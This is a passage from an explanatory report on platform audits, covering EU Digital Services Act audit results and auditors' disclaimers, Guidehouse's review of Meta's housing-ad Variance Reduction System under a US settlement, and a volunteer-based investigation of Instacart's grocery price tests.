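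EY appears in two of the columns, so the differences do not just reflect how different firms work. None of the checks on sensitive data rules out indirect targeting. An advertiser who can't select "people with diabetes" might still reach many of them by choosing people who watch videos about sugar-free cooking.

The researchers also noticed that TikTok got worse conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube got positive conclusions based on claims without supporting figures. If that pattern holds, platforms benefit when their auditors are overconfident. However, the researchers read only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

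### Tests with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests in which automated accounts behave like users and record what the platform shows them. Researchers and journalists already use this method, as the *Wall Street Journal* did in 2021 to investigate TikTok's recommendations. The auditor starts with a question, designs profiles and behaviour that could answer it, runs the accounts, and analyses what they recorded.

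The researchers' example tests the ban on profiling minors for advertisements. The auditor creates two groups of accounts, one with ages from 14 to 17 and the other with ages from 18 to 25, with the same mix of genders, locations and interests, such as gaming, beauty and fitness. Each account builds up a history by searching for and watching videos about its interests. It then uses the platform for up to an hour a day for, say, 20 days, while the auditor counts the advertisements that match those interests. If the minors' accounts do not receive significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults' accounts, the researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

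The method would let an auditor observe a platform's behaviour over weeks and apply the same measure to several platforms. But the proposed conclusion doesn't follow. With few accounts, a real difference between the groups might not reach statistical significance, and the auditor would then wrongly accuse the platform. A platform could also show minors fewer personalised advertisements than adults and still break the rule, because the ban applies regardless of what adults see. An advertisement for a game may also appear because the user is watching a gaming video at that moment, which doesn't require a profile.

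A better test would compare minors with other minors. The auditor could give one group of simulated 15-year-olds a history of watching gaming videos and another group a history of watching beauty videos, then have both groups watch the same new videos. If the gaming group consistently saw more advertisements for games, the platform would have to be using their histories.

Solarova and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. An auditor has to build new software for each platform and adjust it for each question. Simulated users behave less naturally than real ones, and researchers often fail to replicate earlier results. Simulated users also can't show whether a platform keeps proper records or has a capable compliance department. The team therefore wants these tests to supplement the existing audits, which is sensible. An auditor with access to a platform's internal data could also check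 whether the platform treated simulated accounts the same as real ones, which outside researchers can't do.

### The results so far

The first audits appeared in late 2024 and covered 19 services. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. The second cycle, a year later, produced 23 reports. Two services that were due to publish, the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not done so by December 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two cycles:

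| | First cycle (2024) | Second cycle (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |
| Positive conclusions on single obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG describes this as steady improvement, but it audits some of these platforms itself. The last three rows also add up to 100% in each cycle, so they seem to leave out every obligation on which an auditor reached no conclusion. When an auditor withholds an opinion where a predecessor gave a negative one, as happened at X, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

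*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third cycle on 1 December 2026, when only part of it was public. It found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. For child protection, at least, auditors now have a more detailed criterion that the platforms did not write.

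### How a platform can fail overall and pass on systemic risk

Nearly all platforms fail overall because one negative conclusion is enough. Suppose an auditor assesses 75 obligations, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion. The chance of avoiding any negative conclusions is 0.94^75, or about 1%. Real failures tend to cluster on particular platforms and obligations, so a few more platforms avoid a negative opinion than this calculation implies, but an overall negative opinion is still a poor guide to how serious the problems are.

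The most common failure in the second cycle concerned a fairly narrow duty. When someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell them what it decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of platforms a negative conclusion on this. They were much more lenient about systemic risk, which is the broadest part of the law:

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
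|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how recommender systems, moderation, advertising and data use affect those risks (34.2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents (34.3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

A platform can therefore fail for sending late notices and pass on its handling of risks to elections. An auditor can easily show that a notice was late. To fail a platform on systemic risk, the auditor has to say how thorough an assessment should have been or which safeguards would have been enough, and the law gives little guidance on either.

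Most auditors avoided those judgements by checking procedures. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed all 19 reports from the first cycle and found that auditors mainly looked for documented processes and a stated response to each risk. The DSA also requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but none identified a feature that had launched without a required assessment.

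This approach is hard to reconcile with the delegated regulation, which requires auditors to analyse whether a platform's safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Complete documentation can't show that a safeguard is effective. The same caution applies to recommender systems, where negative conclusions fell to zero in the second cycle. KPMG attributes this largely to platforms disclosing the main factors behind their recommendations, though many still explain poorly how much each factor counts. Better disclosure helps users, but it doesn't mean that the recommendations have become safer.

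### X and its first auditor

X, formerly Twitter, was the only platform to receive negative conclusions on systemic risk in the first audit cycle. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, is not one of the large accounting firms and used IT auditing standards instead of ISAE 3000. Ten people, including a machine learning expert and former regulators, worked on the audit between March and August 2024.

FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) found that X had not assessed the risks of each of its recommender systems or measured whether its safeguards worked. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X treated this policy purely as a safeguard, and FTI wanted it to also consider the risks of leaving the posts up. FTI also found weak age checks and could not verify that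 X had kept the documents behind its risk assessment. X withheld some information it considered commercially or legally privileged, so FTI had less evidence in some areas.

These findings were still largely about procedure. FTI did not measure whether X's recommendations spread illegal posts or harmed public debate. But it treated an inadequate risk assessment as a breach of the law, whereas other auditors usually passed the platform and recommended better documentation.

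X accepted some of the smaller recommendations in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), which followed a month later. It repaired the links to its contact forms in several languages, rewrote its explanation of how it recommends content, and promised to add missing figures on users' complaints to its public reports. It refused to introduce stronger age checks, arguing that the DSA does not oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor, and that the company should wait for the Commission's guidelines.

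X also refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on assessing systemic risk. It argued that the Commission, which had been investigating X's compliance with the same duty since December 2023, might interpret the law differently from FTI. That was possible, but it did not explain why X couldn't begin with an uncontroversial step, such as assessing each recommender system. X wrote "Not applicable" where the form asked for alternative measures. Under the rules, a platform that rejects a recommendation should show how else it will comply, so this answer looks inadequate.

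### X and its second auditor

For the second cycle, X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) counts 75 requirements and gives a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51. On 14 others, X reported that no relevant event had occurred, so BDO examined only the design of X's procedures. One of these was the duty to suspend users who frequently post plainly illegal content. X reported no relevant event in ten months, although FTI had referred to such suspensions a year earlier.

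BDO gave no opinion on the remaining ten requirements because the Commission was investigating them. They included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, on which FTI had failed X. BDO's overall opinion was again negative, which is confusing because under the delegated regulation an overall negative opinion follows from at least one negative conclusion, and BDO had reached none. BDO explained that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten gaps. EY had similar gaps in its audits of Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion. X's headline results therefore look like two failures in a row, but BDO's negative opinion came from the requirements it had declined to assess, not from violations like those FTI had found.

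The two auditors also reached different conclusions about X's protection of minors, an obligation that BDO did assess. FTI's earlier conclusion was negative, and BDO's was positive or positive with comments. X may have improved its protections between the audits, or BDO may have accepted a lower standard.

### Why auditors withhold opinions

BDO's approach is common. In the first cycle, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok issued disclaimers of opinion on systemic risk. EY skipped 14 provisions at Facebook and KPMG skipped six at TikTok, both because of Commission investigations. BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG all belong to the European Contact Group, an industry association that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases.

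The firms' stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence that they haven't seen. BDO wrote that it had too little documentation of the Commission's reasons or criteria to identify all the relevant risks or design suitable tests. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

FTI Consulting concluded in 2024 that X's public ad archive contained the required information. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the archive lacked essential data. FTI had apparently missed a serious violation even though it was the most critical auditor of the first cycle, and a firm worried about its liability could reasonably take this as a warning.

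Holznagel argues that the disclaimers have no legal basis. Article 37 tells auditors to assess compliance and makes no exception for obligations under investigation. He considers three possible defences and rejects each of them:

- If the problem is sensitive information, the platform can remove it from the published version. The auditor still has to do the audit.
- If a platform refuses to cooperate, the auditor may be unable to finish. But EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully.
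- If the concern is that a company might incriminate itself, the protection for companies is narrow and would at most limit the use of the information to impose fines. The auditors didn't raise this argument anyway.

The auditors' best reply is that the delegated regulation allows them to explain why they couldn't reach a conclusion. But that provision deals with missing evidence, and most of the evidence about a platform's conduct is in the platform's own systems, which the auditor has a right to examine. The Commission's file might contain more, such as a complaint from a former employee, but an auditor can never be sure of having seen everything, and "reasonable assurance" already allows for that. An investigation should also prompt more testing, because the delegated regulation requires auditors to consider outside warning signs when deciding whether they have reasonable doubts.

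FTI found a simpler solution, which was to give its conclusions and add that they did not prejudge any decision by the Commission. The legal objection is therefore convincing, but the Commission had still not formally responded to it when Albert wrote, after the fine on X. Until it does, the audits will provide the least information where a second opinion would be most useful, and an investigation followed by appeals could leave an obligation unaudited for years.

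### Signs of audit capture

Albert asks whether X's change of auditor means that audit capture has already happened under the DSA. X rejected a critical auditor's main recommendations and then hired one whose industry guidance made a disclaimer likely. AliExpress was the only other platform from the first cycle to change auditors. Other platforms and their auditors could see that X's first auditor lost the client after reaching a negative conclusion on systemic risk.

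The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove why X changed auditors. Changing auditors can protect independence, and some other EU audit rules require it. X would probably have received the same disclaimers from EY, Deloitte or KPMG, which audited nearly all the other platforms. The shared guidance may therefore matter more than X's choice, because a platform has little need to look for a lenient auditor if the firms that do most of the audits have agreed not to give opinions on the hardest questions.

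Auditors give most platforms a negative overall opinion and often criticise how they handle complaints and reports of illegal content. A platform may also keep an auditor that fails it. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI judged Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, and FTI rejected its argument that age checks would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites.

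## The court-supervised review of Meta's housing advertisements

In 2022 the US government and Meta reached a settlement that required Meta to change how its software decides who sees housing advertisements. The settlement led to a formula and numerical targets for judging compliance, and the consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. DSA auditors, by contrast, often avoid the hardest questions because the law doesn't define what would count as compliance.

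### The government's claim

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses an audience, such as adults living near Atlanta, and Meta's software decides which of them see the advertisement. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) found that Facebook delivered real advertisements for jobs and homes unevenly by gender and race, although the targeting was neutral. The advertiser's budget and the content of the advertisement both contributed.

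In the same year, Meta settled with civil rights groups and announced new safeguards for housing, job and credit advertisements (Meta, *Toward fairness in personalized ads*, 2023). The safeguards limited the audiences that advertisers could choose, but Meta's software still decided who saw each advertisement.

On 21 June 2022 the federal government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and in advertisements for it. Private plaintiffs can also win settlements over software, but here the plaintiff was the state. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists three practices that the government challenged:

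- Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by characteristics that the Act protects, such as race and sex.
- Meta offered a "lookalike" tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, partly by using those characteristics.
- Meta's delivery algorithms also relied partly on those characteristics when they chose who in the audience would see an advertisement.

This was the Justice Department's first case about algorithmic bias under the Act. The two sides filed a settlement on the day of the lawsuit, and the judge approved it five days later. Meta denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether its delivery algorithm had broken the law. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was the most the Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. That was a trivial sum for a company of Meta's size, but the settlement mattered because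 of what it required Meta to do.

### What Meta agreed to do

Meta stopped offering the lookalike tool for housing advertisements and promised not to add targeting options related to protected characteristics. It also had the harder task of building the Variance Reduction System (VRS), software that steers each housing advertisement so that its actual audience more closely resembles the people eligible to see it. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) announced that Meta would extend the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not require.

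The settlement left the targets to be set later. The two sides agreed on them in January 2023, and the judge made them a court order, which also secured court oversight until 27 June 2026. Every four months, Meta had to report its results to Guidehouse, which checked whether they met the targets. Meta had to give Guidehouse any information it needed for this, and the Justice Department stressed that the court would make the final decision in any dispute over access.

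The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination but doesn't specify how closely an advertisement's viewers must match its intended audience, so the figure used in this audit was negotiated. It allowed Guidehouse to reach a clear conclusion, instead of letting Meta define success for itself, as platforms do under the DSA. But it applied only to Meta, expired with the settlement, and had to be one that Meta would accept.

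### Variance and coverage

The measure compares the eligible audience with the actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of that group to whom Meta showed the housing advertisement. Meta counts impressions, meaning each time it displays an advertisement.

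Variance is the distance between the make-up of the two audiences. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the calculation, which is the same for sex and for race:

variance = (sum of the absolute differences between each group's eligible share and actual share) ÷ 2

Suppose the eligible audience is half women and half men, but women receive 56% of the impressions and men 44%. Each share differs from the eligible audience by 6 percentage points, so the variance is (6 + 6) ÷ 2 = 6 points. Dividing by two avoids counting the same shift twice, since every point women gain is a point men lose.

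Coverage is the share of advertisements with a variance at or below a limit. The settlement uses limits of 10% and 5%, and the advertisement in this example meets only the 10% limit. If 838 of 1,000 advertisements have a variance of 5% or less for sex, coverage at that limit is 83.8%.

These limits are looser than they sound. In the example, men see the advertisement at 79% of the women's rate, which would fall just short of the four-fifths rule if that rule applied to housing. An advertisement can even pass while excluding a small group entirely. If the eligible audience is 65% white, 18% Hispanic, 10% African American and 7% other, and Meta shows the advertisement to white users in place of all the African Americans, the differences are 10, 0, 10 and 0 points, and the variance is 10 points, which is within the 10% limit.

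It would exceed the 5% limit, but the targets allow many advertisements to do so. Coverage also doesn't measure the direction of the skew. If every advertisement gave African Americans 6% of impressions instead of 10%, and the other groups shared the difference, each advertisement would have a variance of 4 points and Meta would score 100%.

It would be unreasonable to demand perfection, because some variance arises by chance. If Meta showed an advertisement 300 times to randomly chosen people from an audience that was half women, the variance would exceed 5 points about 7% of the time. With 1,000 impressions, this would almost never happen. The settlement excludes advertisements with fewer than 300 impressions and sets separate, higher targets for those with more than 1,000.

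### How Meta estimates race

Users can state their sex in their profiles, but Meta keeps no record of their race. It estimates race using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which starts with census figures on the race of people with the user's surname, then adjusts them for the user's ZIP code.

For example, suppose that 50% of people with a user's surname are white, 40% are African American and 10% belong to other groups. Suppose also that African Americans are four times as likely as members of any other group to live in the user's ZIP code. Multiplying the African American share by four gives weights of 50, 160 and 10, so the estimated chance that the user is African American is 160 ÷ 220, or 73%. Meta assigns a user to a group when the probability passes 50%, so it would classify this user as African American.

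Some of these assignments are wrong. A black user with a common English surname in a mostly white suburb will probably be classified as white. Such errors can make the measured variance too high or too low, depending on how the software treats the misclassified users.

Meta then adds random noise to the totals for each racial group, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out one person's race from them. The noise usually raises the variance. Any random change makes identical eligible and actual audiences differ, but when the two are already far apart, the noise is nearly as likely to reduce the difference as to increase it.

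### The results for September to December 2023

Guidehouse published its third report in March 2024, covering the last four months of 2023. Meta had met all eight targets:

| | Coverage target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Coverage target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
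| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Meta did much better on sex than on race, where its narrowest margin was 1.2 points. More than a third of the advertisements with over 1,000 impressions still exceeded the 5% limit for race. Chance probably explains little of this, though privacy noise and errors in estimating race may explain some.

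The report doesn't show how much the VRS contributed to these results, because Guidehouse did not compare them with delivery before the system started or with similar advertisements that ran without it.

### How Guidehouse checked the figures

Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage from totals that Meta gave it for each advertisement. Its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse did not have records of which users had seen which advertisements.

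To examine the earlier steps, Guidehouse created a million imaginary users, each with a surname, ZIP code and sex, and 1,000 imaginary housing advertisements. Meta put this data through its own process 30 times, and Guidehouse compared the output with its own calculations. The work on the imaginary and real data led to six observations:

- When Meta sampled the eligible audience, the sample had the same mix of sex and estimated race as a random sample would.
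- A sample can still give a different coverage from the full audience. For race within 5%, coverage was 61.3% in the full imaginary audience and averaged 58.3% in Meta's samples.
- Privacy noise can greatly affect a single advertisement. One had a variance of anything from 1.6% to 10.8% across the 30 runs, although the underlying data never changed. Average coverage for race within 5% fell by only 1.3 points.
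- Coverage depends on how sure Meta must be before it assigns a race. When Guidehouse left out the noise and raised the threshold from 50% to 60%, coverage within 5% rose from 61.6% to 62.3%.
- Some of Meta's real samples of the eligible audience were smaller than they should have been.
- Some impressions drop out of the calculation because Meta doesn't know the user's sex or ZIP code, the ZIP code has fewer than 100 adults, or the advertisement reached fewer than ten people that day.

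Guidehouse concluded that none of these changed the result. Its tests support that view for the second, third and fourth, since each of Meta's choices lowered coverage and so made the targets harder to meet. Noise could raise coverage if many advertisements were just above a limit, because it would move some of them below it. Guidehouse checked for this and found more advertisements just below each limit than just above it.

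Guidehouse's check for missing impressions was weaker. It compared the number of impressions in the sex calculation with the number in the race calculation, and the two differed by more than 20% for less than 1% of advertisements. But the totals would still match if 15% of impressions were missing from both calculations.

### The sampling fault

Guidehouse's questions about sampling led Meta to discover a fault in its system. Meta keeps the full eligible audience only briefly, because storing it would take too much space. Each day it draws a sample of 6,000 people for each advertisement, or everyone if the audience is smaller. An alarm was supposed to sound if more than 1% of samples in a day fell below 75% of the requested size. The alarm did not sound from 24 November to the end of December 2023, although about 10% of samples fell below that threshold.

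To see whether this mattered, Guidehouse treated 385 people as an adequate sample, which more than 99.7% of the samples reached. As a worst case, it counted every advertisement with a smaller sample as a failure at both limits, which lowered coverage by at most 0.04 points. Meta had no sampling data for September to late November, so Guidehouse scaled the figure up to the whole four months and got 0.13 points, well below the smallest margin of 1.2 points. The fault would have had to be more than ten times as damaging in the earlier months to reverse the result.

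A sample of 385 is a poor choice because it is the standard size for estimating a percentage to within 5 points, and the limit being tested is itself 5 points. A sample that small can't reliably distinguish an advertisement with a variance of 3 from one with a variance of 7. Guidehouse's conclusion probably still holds, because random sampling errors, like privacy noise, tend to increase the measured variance and make Meta's results look worse.

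Meta replaced the faulty software on 16 January 2024. In the fourth report, Guidehouse confirmed that the new version returned at least 75% of the requested sample more than 99.9% of the time.

### What the reviewer could establish

Guidehouse calculated its figures from the same totals Meta used, so the exact match between their results shows only that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. Any error in the totals would have affected both sets of figures equally.

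The imaginary data was meant to cover this gap by testing how Meta produced the totals, but Guidehouse's test passed while the live system was failing. Meta's samples from the imaginary audiences were close to full size, and the test used a maximum of 5,000 people, while the live system's maximum was 6,000. Guidehouse would have needed regular access to the live system's records, or at least its error logs, to find faults like this without relying on Meta to look for them.

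Guidehouse also depended on Meta to identify which advertisements were for housing. The settlement required Meta to check a sample for mistakes and report the number to Guidehouse and the Justice Department, but the March 2024 report doesn't give that number. It matters because Meta had left some housing advertisements out of its calculations. According to the fourth report, Meta excluded them because the advertiser had also marked them as something else, such as employment. Guidehouse added them back, and Meta still met every target.

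Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, which is a reason for caution, but less so than when platforms choose their auditors under the DSA, because the Justice Department had to consent and also received Meta's compliance reports. The targets also left Guidehouse little room to be lenient, since coverage of 56% would have been a failure regardless of its judgment. Guidehouse had more discretion in deciding what to test and whether Meta's methods were "reasonable". The 2023 agreement had already settled some of those methods, including the use of sampling and privacy noise, so Guidehouse could measure their effects but could not change the methods.

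Meta could meet the targets without giving people a fairer chance of seeing housing advertisements. Because the measure counts impressions, Meta could show an advertisement ten times each to 50 men and once each to 500 women. Each sex would receive 500 impressions, so the variance for an evenly split audience would be zero, but ten times as many women would have seen the advertisement. Meta could also reduce the variance by showing an advertisement to fewer people. If 560 women and 440 men would otherwise have seen it once each, cutting the number of women to 440 would equalize the impressions without showing the advertisement to any more men.

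Guidehouse's job was to check the targets, so it had no reason to look into either possibility. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, a study by outside researchers, examined how far the settlement's terms and the VRS had reduced discrimination in practice. Upturn's explainer based on the study, *Evaluating Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025), says the study identified "structural deficiencies" in Meta's efforts.

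### Later reports and the end of the settlement

Coverage rose in each of the reports below, which give these results for estimated race within the 5% limit, for advertisements with at least 300 impressions:

| Report | Period | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | January–April 2023 | 48.5% | 52.1% |
| Third | September–December 2023 | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Fourth | January–April 2024 | 56.8% | 59.5% |
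| Fifth | May–August 2024 | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Guidehouse's second report also confirmed that Meta had complied. The improvement is encouraging, but the periods are not fully comparable because in 2023 Meta counted only advertisements that started and finished within the four-month period. From 2024 it planned to include any that finished in the period, which adds longer campaigns. The targets stopped rising after December 2023, so by the fifth report Meta was 7 points above its target and did not have to improve further.

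The reviews became more thorough over time. The first, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), made only three observations and did not test Meta's sampling. It found that privacy noise cut the share of advertisements with variance within 5% from 54.2% to 32.9% in its made-up data, because many of those advertisements were close to the limit. In the fifth report, Guidehouse noted that noise could also work in Meta's favour. When noise would make a group's number of impressions negative, Meta sets the number to zero, which can lower the variance for advertisements with few impressions. Guidehouse considered this practice reasonable because an advertisement can't have fewer than zero impressions.

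The fifth report, from October 2024 with an update that December, is the last one on the Justice Department's case page. The department last updated the page in January 2025, although the settlement required Meta to keep reporting until June 2026, so Guidehouse may have written later reports that the department didn't post there. As of November 2025, the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page showed no filings or rulings after January 2023, so the judge apparently never had to settle a dispute over access.

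Meta has kept its limits on targeting. Its *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for software developers updated five weeks before the settlement ended, bars US housing advertisers from choosing an audience by gender, ZIP code or similarity to existing customers. The help page for these categories still covered housing in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies.

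Neither page mentions the VRS, and it is unclear whether Meta still uses it. The limits on targeting do not replace it, because the 2019 study found uneven delivery even when the targeting was neutral. If Meta no longer has to report its coverage, outsiders will have to test the system themselves to learn how it delivers housing advertisements.

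## Outside audits and public exposure: Instacart's price tests and facial analysis

In December 2025 three American non-profits, acting as outside auditors, reported that the grocery platform Instacart was showing shoppers different prices for the same items at the same store. Instacart ended the practice 13 days later. By then it reportedly also faced a federal investigation, so publicity may not have been the only cause.

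### How the volunteers compared prices

Instacart's customers order from supermarkets online, and a worker usually collects the items for pickup or delivery. In 2022 the company bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments. Instacart told retailers that the software could raise their sales by 1% to 3% and that shoppers would not know they were in an experiment.

Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, investigated these experiments with Consumer Reports, which tests products, and More Perfect Union, a news organisation. They had only black-box access, so they recruited volunteers to look at prices together. In September 2025 they ran five tests, three at Safeway stores and two at Target stores. Four took place over video calls and followed the same steps:

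1. The volunteers opened Instacart and entered the address of the same store.
2. They chose to collect the order where possible, so that delivery charges could not affect the prices.
3. Researchers helped them add the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets.
4. At the end of the hour they took screenshots of the prices, without buying anything.
5. They answered questions about their age, race, gender and income, and in some tests about how often they used Instacart.

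For the fifth test, volunteers met in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington, D.C. The results looked the same as those from the video calls, so the shoppers' locations probably don't explain the price differences.

Accounts of the investigation give different sample sizes. Groundwork Collaborative's *New Report Exposes Instacart’s Hidden Price Games* (2025), a press release, cites data from more than 400 shoppers. The researchers received prices from 437 people but analysed only 193 submissions, 179 from the video calls and 14 from the conference room. They rejected the rest because screenshots were missing or people had chosen the wrong package size, quantity or store.

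Losing more than half of the submissions barely weakens the main finding, because two valid screenshots are enough to prove that two people saw different prices. The loss matters more for estimates of how many shoppers saw each price. The volunteers were also unusual, since many were active members of Consumer Reports and all could manage a video call, a shopping app and screenshots at once.

### What the screenshots showed

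Shoppers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. Among those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79.

The totals varied less than the individual prices, because a shopper with dear crackers might have cheap carrots:

| Store | Lowest total reported | Highest total reported | Gap |
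|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

The researchers put the average variation at about 7%. The gaps in the table average slightly over 6%, perhaps because the researchers did not publish every total.

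Some discounts also looked as if they might not be real. Every shopper at the Seattle store could buy a box of saltine crackers for $3.99, but Instacart showed some of them an "original" price of $5.93 and others $5.99 or $6.69. Federal guidance treats a discount from a fictitious original price as deceptive, so the discounts may be a bigger legal problem for Instacart than charging shoppers different prices.

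In November, 88 more volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. The researchers kept these results out of their calculations.

### Why a shopper saw a particular price

Everyone shopped at the same store at the same time, so a sale or a change in demand can't explain the price differences. Instacart must have treated the shoppers differently, but the screenshots can't show whether it did so at random or based on their personal data.

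In Saint Paul, nearly every shopper belonged to one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw identical prices for the whole basket. If ten items each had two possible prices and the software chose each price separately, there would be 1,024 possible sets of prices, and hardly any two of 40 shoppers would see the same set. So the software was apparently assigning people to groups and giving each group its own prices. But the screenshots would look the same whether it assigned people by lottery or by income.

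Instacart says the experiments were short A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of something to random groups of customers and compares how they respond. It denies using personal, demographic or behavioural data to set item prices.

To test Instacart's account, the researchers compared average prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, then used regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The differences were small and not statistically significant. That fits Instacart's account, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. For example, if 20 men and 20 women shopped at one store, their totals typically varied by about $2, and women really paid $1 more on average, a standard test would miss the difference about two times in three. Combining the five tests makes differences easier to detect, but the researchers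 had no shopping histories for the Safeway tests.

*Same Cart, Different Price*, Gardner and Gedye's (2026) slides for a United Nations working group, cites patents that describe using purchase history, age and income. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep its options open. This is plausible, and a patent shows what a company has considered doing, not necessarily what it does.

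The researchers recorded prices after discounts, which is a better reason for doubt. Instacart told them that food brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide who gets a discount. So even if Instacart set item prices at random, personal data could still have affected what some shoppers were asked to pay.

An outside auditor could investigate further with simulated users like those proposed for DSA audits, giving new accounts randomly chosen shopping histories and comparing the prices Instacart shows each one. A regulator could simply order Instacart to hand over the code and records that show how it assigned each shopper to a group.

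### Testing the $1,200 estimate

The investigation's most quoted figure was $1,200, the amount the price differences could cost a family each year. The researchers started with Instacart's estimate that a household of four spends $363 per person per month on groceries, or $17,424 a year. They multiplied this by the 7% variation in basket totals and got about $1,220.

Instacart called the estimate "wildly misleading". It said the researchers had used a single, atypical basket and extrapolated the results of short, random tests to a whole year.

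The objection about time is the stronger one. The 7% is roughly the gap between the most expensive and cheapest baskets, so a household would pay an extra $1,200 only if it landed in the most expensive group every week instead of the cheapest. If the groups were random, the differences would even out over the year. Consumer Reports' *Investigate Instacart’s AI pricing of groceries* (2025), a petition, calls the figure a "swing", which is fair. But it doesn't follow that a household exposed to average fluctuations will spend an extra $1,200, as the full report also says.

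The North Canton results give a more realistic estimate of the extra cost. About 63% of shoppers there had one of the two lowest totals, $84.43 or $84.81, while 21% had $87.91 and 13% had $90.47. The average basket therefore cost about 2% more than the cheapest, or roughly $350 more a year.

How much the tests cost shoppers depends on what they would have paid without them, which may not be the cheapest price. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins at $4.89, 22% at $4.69, 8% at $4.31 and 8% at $3.99, for an average of $4.73. The researchers didn't know the normal price. If it was $4.89, the test saved shoppers an average of 16 cents a box, but if it was $4.31, the test cost them an average of 42 cents.

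This also weakens one of Gardner and Gedye's replies to Instacart. The company said that most customers see the standard price, and Gardner and Gedye answered that 92% of shoppers in Seattle would have paid more than the lowest total. Both statements can be true if the standard price is near the top of the range.

Instacart is partly right about the basket. The researchers used two similar shopping lists, one for each chain, with mostly packaged food and no milk, bread or fresh meat. If retailers mostly tested prices on packaged food, the cost of a family's full weekly shop would vary by less than 7%.

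But Instacart's defence omits the purpose of the tests, which was to show retailers how sensitive shoppers are to the price of each product. The company says this helps retailers decide where to cut prices, yet it also advertised that Eversight could increase the profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. If retailers used the results to raise prices where shoppers were least likely to notice, everyone would pay more after the test ended, and comparing what shoppers paid during the test would not reveal it.

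### From publication to the end of the tests

The investigation began to change Instacart's conduct before it was published. The researchers presented their findings to the companies in October and November 2025. Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how much to add. It said those tests had ended. So Instacart had been running the price tests itself at two of the five stores, although its public defence stressed that retailers control their own prices.

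The three groups published their findings on 9 December. On the same day, Senator Ruben Gallego announced a bill against using personal data to set individual prices. Over the next two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. One letter, published by Senator Klobuchar's office (2025), repeated the finding that nearly three-quarters of the products had varied in price.

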